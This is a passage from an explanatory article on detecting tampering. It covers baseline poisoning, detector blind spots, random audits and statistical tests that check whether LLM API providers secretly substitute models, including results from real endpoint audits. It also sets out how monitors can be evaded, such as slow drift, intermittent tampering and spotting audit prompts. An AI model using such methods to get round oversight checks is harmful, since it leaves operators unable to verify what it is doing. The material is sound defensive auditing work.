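Kloft and Laskov also prove a strict upper limit on the movement if the attacker supplies only a limited share of the data, or if the operator stops the attack once false alarms exceed a set rate. The second condition works because a displaced baseline makes honest cases look unusual. Tests on real web traffic agreed with their calculations. The lender could similarly stop updating its baseline when cases it has verified as honest set off more alarms than usual.

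Some changes escape detection even with unlimited data. Hinder and colleagues prove that common detectors with a fixed, growing or sliding reference window each have such blind spots. These result from which periods the detector compares, so a better statistical test doesn't remove them. For example, if a fault adds 100 approvals every Monday, two consecutive weeks that both contain the fault will have matching totals, so comparing them won't reveal it.

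In 500 simulated runs of each combination of data and detector, the detectors missed almost exactly the changes that the theory predicted they would miss. Combining detectors can leave fewer changes undetected, since a change then goes unnoticed only if every detector misses it. Detectors that look for any change within a single window don't have this particular weakness. Hinder and colleagues caution that the missed patterns may be numerically unstable, so small deviations from them might be detectable in practice.

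### Defences and their costs

Keeping a fixed reference beside the rolling one shows how far the rolling baseline has moved. If daily approvals rise by five each month, they are 60 a day higher after a year. Over a week, that is 420 extra approvals, or 4.9 binomial standard deviations above the fixed reference. The drawback is that genuine drift sets off a growing number of alarms. Someone has to investigate them, preferably with a replay test, before approving a new reference. If new references are approved without investigation, the fixed reference will follow the drift too, only more slowly than the rolling one.

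Secret probes are more likely to catch intermittent tampering if they are sent at random times. Suppose an intruder's lower cut-off is active for only 5% of the day. A probe sent at the same hour every night might never fall in that period, but if 90 probes are sent at random times, there is a 99% chance that at least one will.

Engineers use a related method called dynamic watermarking. Equipment that hasn't been tampered with adds a small random signal to its commands, and the sensor readings should reflect that signal. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) proves, for several linear control systems, that a sensor reporting false readings can stay undetected only if the average power of its distortion is zero in the long run. This does not rule out a brief distortion. The method itself need not be secret. In the power-grid version in *An Online Detection Framework for Cyber Attacks on Automatic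 Generation Control* (2017), even the signal's probability distribution is public, and only its actual values are secret.

Changing conditions can still make the tests unreliable. In simulations of autonomous vehicles, Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems*, found that badly designed tests could not distinguish a sensor attack from wind. The proof for linear control systems does not apply to a lender's model, because the model is not such a system. The lender also has to keep its invented applicants out of its accounts and training data.

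**Random audits of individual decisions.** Election officials check results by examining randomly chosen paper ballots. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, explain that the number of ballots needed grows with the inverse square of the winning margin if auditors only test whether the sampled votes support the reported winner. It grows only with the inverse of the margin if they compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it.

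The lender can benefit in the same way by replaying individual decisions. If it audits a random 200 of its 5,000 decisions each day, each wrongful approval has a 4% chance of being checked. The lender finds the first one after 25 wrongful approvals on average, and has a 99% chance of finding one by the 113th, whether they happen in one day or over a month. Tampering more slowly therefore no longer increases the total harm before detection. The same applies to a provider that secretly answers a small share of requests with a cheaper model, if auditors can check individual answers.

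This advantage depends on audits rarely finding innocent errors. Suppose the lender checks payslips by telephone and finds honest mistakes in 1% of files. To detect wrongful approvals in an extra 0.1% of files at three standard deviations, it would need about 89,000 checks. Without the honest mistakes, about 4,600 checks would give a 99% chance of finding at least one wrongful approval.

Audits also need trustworthy records, and preparing them can take longer than the checks. In the model by Fuller and colleagues, counting the ballots in each batch beforehand takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins. Finding a particular ballot can also be slow, because some voting machines shuffle ballots to protect privacy. A lender would similarly need a log that stores each application and original decision before anyone can alter them.

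Limiting the harm one output can do helps even if no check raises an alarm. If a wrongful approval costs the lender $5,000 on average, the 1,890 wrongful approvals in the first table cost about $9.5 million. Making first loans smaller, so that the average loss fell to $1,000, would cut the total to about $1.9 million, but honest new customers would also get less money. The lender could instead require a second employee to approve every changed decision. This would stop the bribed employee from acting alone, but it would delay corrections for applicants whom the model wrongly rejected.

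## How are language models behind an API checked?

Suppose the lender also pays an outside provider for API access to a language model that summarises applicants' bank statements. The provider advertises an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, so the lender could run a trusted copy. But an exact replay test would not work, because the same statement can produce a different summary each time even if the provider is honest.

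### Why honest answers vary

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, called a logit, and a program draws the next token at random with probability

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the program picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% of the time at T = 0.5, and almost always near T = 0.

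Hardware adds unintended variation. As with exact replays, the rounding can depend on which other requests the computer processes at the same time. Successive requests may also go to different GPUs. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks. The log probabilities of the possible next tokens (the logarithms of P(i) at T = 1) kept fluctuating around their averages.

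Honest providers run the same model differently. They choose their own temperature, and some exclude the least probable tokens or apply penalties that make repeated words less likely. Some add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the customer never sees. Many save memory by quantising the model, which means storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 or 32. Customers seldom learn of these choices. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, found that only two of nine providers disclosed any technique that changes the distribution of answers.

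### The composite null hypothesis

An ordinary test compares the provider's answers with one reference, such as the lender's own copy at its default settings. A provider that applies a repetition penalty would fail that test without substituting anything. The lender therefore needs a composite null hypothesis, which allows many honest configurations:

H₀: for some configuration c in the set C, the advertised model running under c produced these answers

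C contains every configuration that the lender accepts as honest, and the false-alarm rate has to stay below its limit for each of them.

Gao and colleagues used a set of two references, the published weights in 32-bit and in 16-bit precision. They tested a provider's answers against each and raised an alarm only if both tests rejected. With each test at the 1% level, a provider running the 16-bit version triggers a false alarm at most 1% of the time, because the test against that version must also reject. However, the combined test has less power to detect a substitute, which passes if its answers resemble either version.

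The choice of C depends partly on the contract, because statistics cannot determine whether a customer who paid for "the model" should accept a 4-bit copy. The test fails honest providers if C is too narrow and misses substitutes if C is too broad.

### Tests that need only text

Gao and colleagues' test compares a set of answers from the API with a set from the reference. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a similarity function that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.

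The researchers used 25 prompts with ten answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Against quantised models and models that add a hidden watermark to their text, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It always detected a swap for a model from another family, but its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family. When the researchers trained a model further on new data, the test detected the change more than half of the time after just 42 training steps.

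In the summer of 2024, they then audited 31 endpoints, each a single model served by one provider. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of one Llama model differed from the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang co-founded Together AI, a provider whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this tie and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

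*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports less favourable results. When the substitute was a quantised copy of a small model, this test detected it less than 20% of the time and usually close to 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. The study also found large distances between copies of the same model, even from a reputable provider.

Comparing outputs position by position is also fragile. "Loan" and " loan" look almost identical to a reader, but the extra space shifts every letter, so no position matches. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in Hugging Face's API, which left out the space at the start of each answer. The MMD test flagged the endpoint in every trial, but in only 21% of trials once the researchers restored the space.

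Their own test uses the wording of an answer less literally. At the lender it would work as follows:

1. Send 100 ordinary prompts to the API, once each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the trusted copy.
3. Score every answer. At each position, the trusted copy ranks all possible tokens by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens actually used.
4. Find the position r of the API's answer among the 100 trusted ones, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest.

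If the provider runs the same model with the same settings, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If a substitute often uses words that the trusted copy finds improbable, the values bunch near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of the n values. The lender pays for only 100 API answers but has to generate 10,000 of its own. Because the prompts are ordinary and each appears once, a dishonest provider would find it harder to recognise the audit and send those requests to the real model.

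Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers given by a substitute between 0% and 100% and averaged their test's power over that range. For 4-bit copies of three models, the average was between 39% and 64%, compared with 21% to 63% for MMD. For 8-bit copies, it was only 5% to 13%. Hidden system prompts that removed a model's safety limits were much easier to detect, averaging 86% to 90%. They did not test a provider that knew the method and used that knowledge to choose which prompts the substitute would answer.

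The two models compared in these experiments ran with the same temperature and other settings. The lender can't assume that a real provider's settings will match, and an undisclosed penalty could also make r uneven.

### Tests for change over time

The lender has no trusted copy of a closed model such as GPT-4.1, but it can compare today's answers with earlier ones from the same endpoint. This comparison will reveal a change but not a substitute that was there from the start.

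Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability tracking works with APIs that return the probabilities of the most likely tokens as well as the text. About 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, did so. The method repeatedly asks for one token in reply to "x" and averages each candidate token's log probability in two periods. The statistic is the average absolute difference over the n tokens:

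S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ(new) − āᵢ(old)|

The p-value is calculated from random splits of the pooled samples, as with MMD. Sending one request an hour costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, while a version of Gao and colleagues' test that sends 25 prompts an hour costs $146.

Log-probability tracking was also much more sensitive than the MMD test. In tests on 290 altered models, it had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for the MMD test. It worked well at detecting deleted weights even when only one in 1,024 was missing, while the MMD test worked well only when half were missing.

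The researchers then followed 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, all but three in open-weight models. They compared each day's samples with the previous day's and set a very high limit, 12 standard deviations above the recent average, so they might have missed a provider that moved traffic to a new model over several weeks. In one case the returned words changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers put down to a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

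None of the contacted providers confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer. Some of the 37 may therefore be false alarms. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

A later method, from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only text. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. They resemble the invented applications that score close to 600 in the lender's probe set. If the first token's logit exceeds the second's by g, the chance of picking it over the second is

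1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

With g = 0 the chance is 50% at any temperature. Suppose an update to the model raises g to 0.05. At T = 1 the chance becomes 51%, a change that would take thousands of requests to notice. At T = 0.01 it becomes 99%, so one of the two answers almost disappears.

The method finds border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each at T = 0 and keeping those that produce different answers. It found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. It then takes 50 reference samples of each chosen prompt and later compares them with three new samples.

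Three samples of one prompt are not enough. If two answers are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same answer three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, which would look as if the other answer had disappeared. The researchers therefore average the difference over five prompts. In their experiments, this gave an AUC of 0.90, with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative cost $67 a year and reached 0.88.

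Researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them: the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. This change was legitimate, at least for customers who read the changelog.

### Checks that need the provider's help

A cooperative provider can remove most of the uncertainty about settings. DiFR, the method from Karvonen and colleagues, starts from a full specification of the model, its precision, the temperature and other sampling settings, and the seed. The seed is a number that determines every pseudo-random draw, so an answer generated with these settings should be reproducible except for small rounding differences.

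The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and measures how far the copy's predictions differ from the tokens the provider returned. The null hypothesis is that harmless numerical noise explains every discrepancy, and the alternative is that the provider used other weights, another precision or other settings. Because the provider has committed to specific temperature and penalty settings, the verifier would not have to allow for a range of them. It would need a trusted copy of the model and enough computing power to process each answer it checks.

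*TOPLOC* (2025) has the provider save a compact record of the model's internal calculations with each answer. Rounding differences between hardware would break an ordinary cryptographic hash. TOPLOC uses locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar numbers similar codes, so a verifier with different hardware can still recognise an honest calculation. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, less than a thousandth of the space needed to store the internal values themselves. In the developers' own tests, the method detected every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the precision, with no false alarms.

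*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes TOPLOC in use. The project trained a model with answers generated on computers it did not control, paid for valid work and penalised invalid work. Verification ran up to 100 times faster than generating the answers, and the verifiers could save more computation by checking random batches. If they checked 5% of batches and cheating saved a provider $1 per batch, a penalty above $20 would make cheating unprofitable on average, even without counting the lost payment.

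Cryptographic proofs of the calculation would be more conclusive, but Chauvin and colleagues note that they take several minutes to produce for a model with 13 billion weights. All of these methods need the provider's cooperation, and a provider that substitutes models has little reason to cooperate.

### API-TAIL

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to detect partial substitution, in which a provider sends, say, 10% of requests to a cheaper model. They use only the text of the answers and allow for a wide range of honest settings. They expect an honest change of settings to make all the answers somewhat more or less typical of the advertised model, while a substitute adds individual answers that are very untypical of it.

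**The surprisal score.** The auditor runs each answer through a trusted copy of the advertised model. The surprisal of token t is sₜ = −log P(token), so improbable tokens have high surprisal. The model's probabilities also determine the average surprisal Hₜ at that position and its variance σₜ². The score for the whole answer is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

For answers that the model itself generated at the same temperature, the distribution of z is roughly bell-shaped, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

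Suppose that at each of 30 positions, the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. An honest answer contains three of the less likely tokens on average. If an answer contains nine, the sum of the differences is 13.2 and the variance is 13.0, so z = 13.2/√13.0 ≈ 3.7.

Nine unlikely tokens might be normal if the provider uses a high temperature. At T = 1.5, the less likely token's probability rises from 10% to about 19%, and the same answer has a z of only 1.6. The method therefore includes a step called temperature alignment, which tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and chooses the one that brings the sum of the whole batch's scores closest to zero. A few substituted answers change this choice only slightly. In one experiment, replacing 10% of answers moved the fitted temperature from 0.498 to 0.567.

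The auditor counts the answers whose z is still above 3. To set a threshold for this count, Mei and colleagues generated answers with the advertised model under 16 to 19 honest configurations, covering different temperatures, cut-offs, penalties, system prompts and precisions. They simulated 2,000 audits for each configuration and took the 95th percentile of the count. The threshold is the highest of these percentiles, so the false-alarm rate is at most about 5% for every configuration in the set.

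The method was tested on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, at 26 "plain" endpoints that seemed honest. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and a fixed temperature, while long answers had up to 400 tokens and used the provider's default settings. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

| | Qwen, short | Qwen, long | Gemma, short | Gemma, long |
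|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers above 3 allowed, out of 200 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Highest false-alarm rate at a plain endpoint | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 6.9% |
| Power at 10% substitution, 200 requests | 33% | 69% | 89% | 100% |
| Power at 10% substitution, 400 requests | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

The substitute in the table is either the previous release of Qwen, from an outside provider, or a cheaper model from the Gemma family. Across all the substitutes tried, power at 10% substitution and 200 requests was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, model and answer length. Substitutes from other model families were easiest to detect.

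The threshold explains why substitution by a closely related model is hard to detect. In 200 requests with 10% substitution, about 20 answers come from the substitute. On short Qwen answers, the method raises an alarm only if at least eight answers score above 3. If no genuine answer scores that high, 40% of the substituted ones must look very untypical, and the previous release of the same model often doesn't produce that many untypical answers.

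Without alignment, with the temperature fixed at 1, the threshold had to cover every temperature an honest provider might use, and the test's power fell to zero in three of the table's four columns. Using only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which is all that many APIs reveal, reduced power on long Qwen answers from 69% to 8%.

#### Where API-TAIL fails

The method depends on the auditor including the right configurations in the honest set. When Mei and colleagues left out penalties, 26.9% of audits on short answers flagged an endpoint run by Qwen's own developer. They knew to include penalties because they had found in an earlier study that this endpoint applies one. An auditor may not know this about a less familiar provider.

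Even with the full set, the test flagged one Qwen endpoint, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. On long answers, it also flagged two Gemma endpoints with 4-bit weights in about 35% of audits. The researchers classed these endpoints as "special" and left them out of the 26, so the maximum false-alarm rate of 6.9% does not apply to them.

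The test's most serious miss was the previous release of Qwen, served on the developer's own platform. On long answers, the test never detected the substitution when 10% of the answers came from this model, even with 400 requests, and its power was only 7% when a quarter did. When the outside provider served the same release, the test's power was 69% at 10% substitution. Detection can therefore depend as much on how the substitute is served as on which model it is.

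The study's design probably makes its results look better than a lender should expect. Mei and colleagues judged endpoints honest from their documentation and a short test, so they would have counted an endpoint as honest even if it secretly substituted a few answers. When they simulated substitutions, the remaining answers came from their own copy of the model at default settings, rather than from a provider with unusual settings.

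The paper is a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, a company that adapted its rivals' tests for the comparison. With thresholds set over the same honest configurations, both the MMD test and the rank-based test had zero power against 10% substitution on short answers. This supports the claim that allowing for many settings makes substitution harder to detect. But the adapted MMD test used two answers per prompt instead of the original ten. A separate check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt also had zero power, though the company chose the 11 honest configurations it used.

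A false-alarm rate of a few per cent also matters when most providers are honest. Suppose one provider in 20 substitutes 10% of its answers, and an audit flags 69% of such providers and 6.9% of honest ones. An alarm then raises the odds that a provider is substituting tenfold, from 1/19 to 10/19, so only about 34% of flagged providers would be substituting. Repeating the audit would remove some chance errors, but an honest provider with an unusual penalty could fail every time.

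### Audits of real gateways

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models*. These services resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often at a discount or in countries where the official provider does not sell. They do not document where their answers come from. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and audited 24 endpoints, eight models at each of three popular services.

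They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised:

| Advertised model | Closest match |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, at two services |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B at one service and GPT-4o at another |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 at one service |
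| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash at two services |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B at one service and DeepSeek-V3-0324 at another |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the reasoning step, at two services |

Three more endpoints matched the right model but at an unusually large distance. To measure the method's errors, the researchers built six endpoints whose true models they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3% of trials and missed substitutes in 5%. At the 3% rate, chance would produce fewer than one false flag among 24 honest endpoints. This result is reassuring about random error, but the test included only three honest endpoints, all run by the researchers, so it is weak evidence of how often an unusual system prompt or penalty would cause a false flag.

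The MMD test missed 19% of substitutions in the same calibration. On the real services, its results mostly agreed with the fingerprints. One exception was a service where Gemini-2.0-flash had matched Gemini-2.5-flash, but the MMD test detected no difference on mathematics problems.

Accuracy tests can miss a swapped model, or suggest a swap where the fingerprint shows none. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% on a set of hard science questions, close to GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%, so a customer who compared only those scores would probably not notice the swap. The gap was clearer on competition mathematics, where they scored 3.3% and 14.4%. Gemini-2.5-flash's fingerprint matched at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% through Google's own API. The three services agreed with the official answers at nearly the same rate, about 49.6%. A shared supplier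 or setting might explain this, but Zhang and colleagues say that accuracy figures alone cannot establish the cause.

They chose the three services for their popularity and range of models, so the 45.83% is not an estimate for the whole market, and it does not apply to established providers. Zhu and colleagues found significant differences for one Llama model at Nebius and Novita, but no significant difference for a Gemma model at Nebius. They did not identify what caused the differences.

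### Why a difference does not prove intent

Zhang and colleagues call it a "deceptive model claim" when a service sells one model and the fingerprint matches another, but they state that the term does not establish what the operator intended. In four of their 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised. A service trying to save money would be unlikely to answer requests for GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, so a routing error or a mistaken fingerprint seems more likely in those four cases.

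A reseller may also not know that a model has been substituted. Eleven of the 17 services run on open-source software that pools access to several suppliers and routes requests between them. If a supplier swaps the model, the reseller's customers receive answers from the wrong model even though the reseller forwarded their requests correctly.

Established companies have similar problems in their own systems. In 2025 a fault at Anthropic sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers, and xAI blamed an unauthorised edit for Grok's statements about South Africa. An outside observer could mistake either for a deliberate change by the provider.

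If the lender's provider fails a test, the lender should first repeat it with matching settings, look for formatting differences such as missing spaces, and read the changelog. The lender can then ask which model, precision and system prompt the provider used. A refusal to answer isn't proof of fraud, since providers may want to keep their infrastructure private.

To check whether the provider treats audits differently from ordinary use, the lender could send some prompts that are obviously part of an audit and others that look like ordinary bank statements, at random times and from different accounts. If the advertised model answered the obvious tests and a cheaper one answered the rest, the provider would probably be trying to avoid detection. The lender would still need to rule out an innocent reason, such as a system that routes short questions and long documents to different servers.
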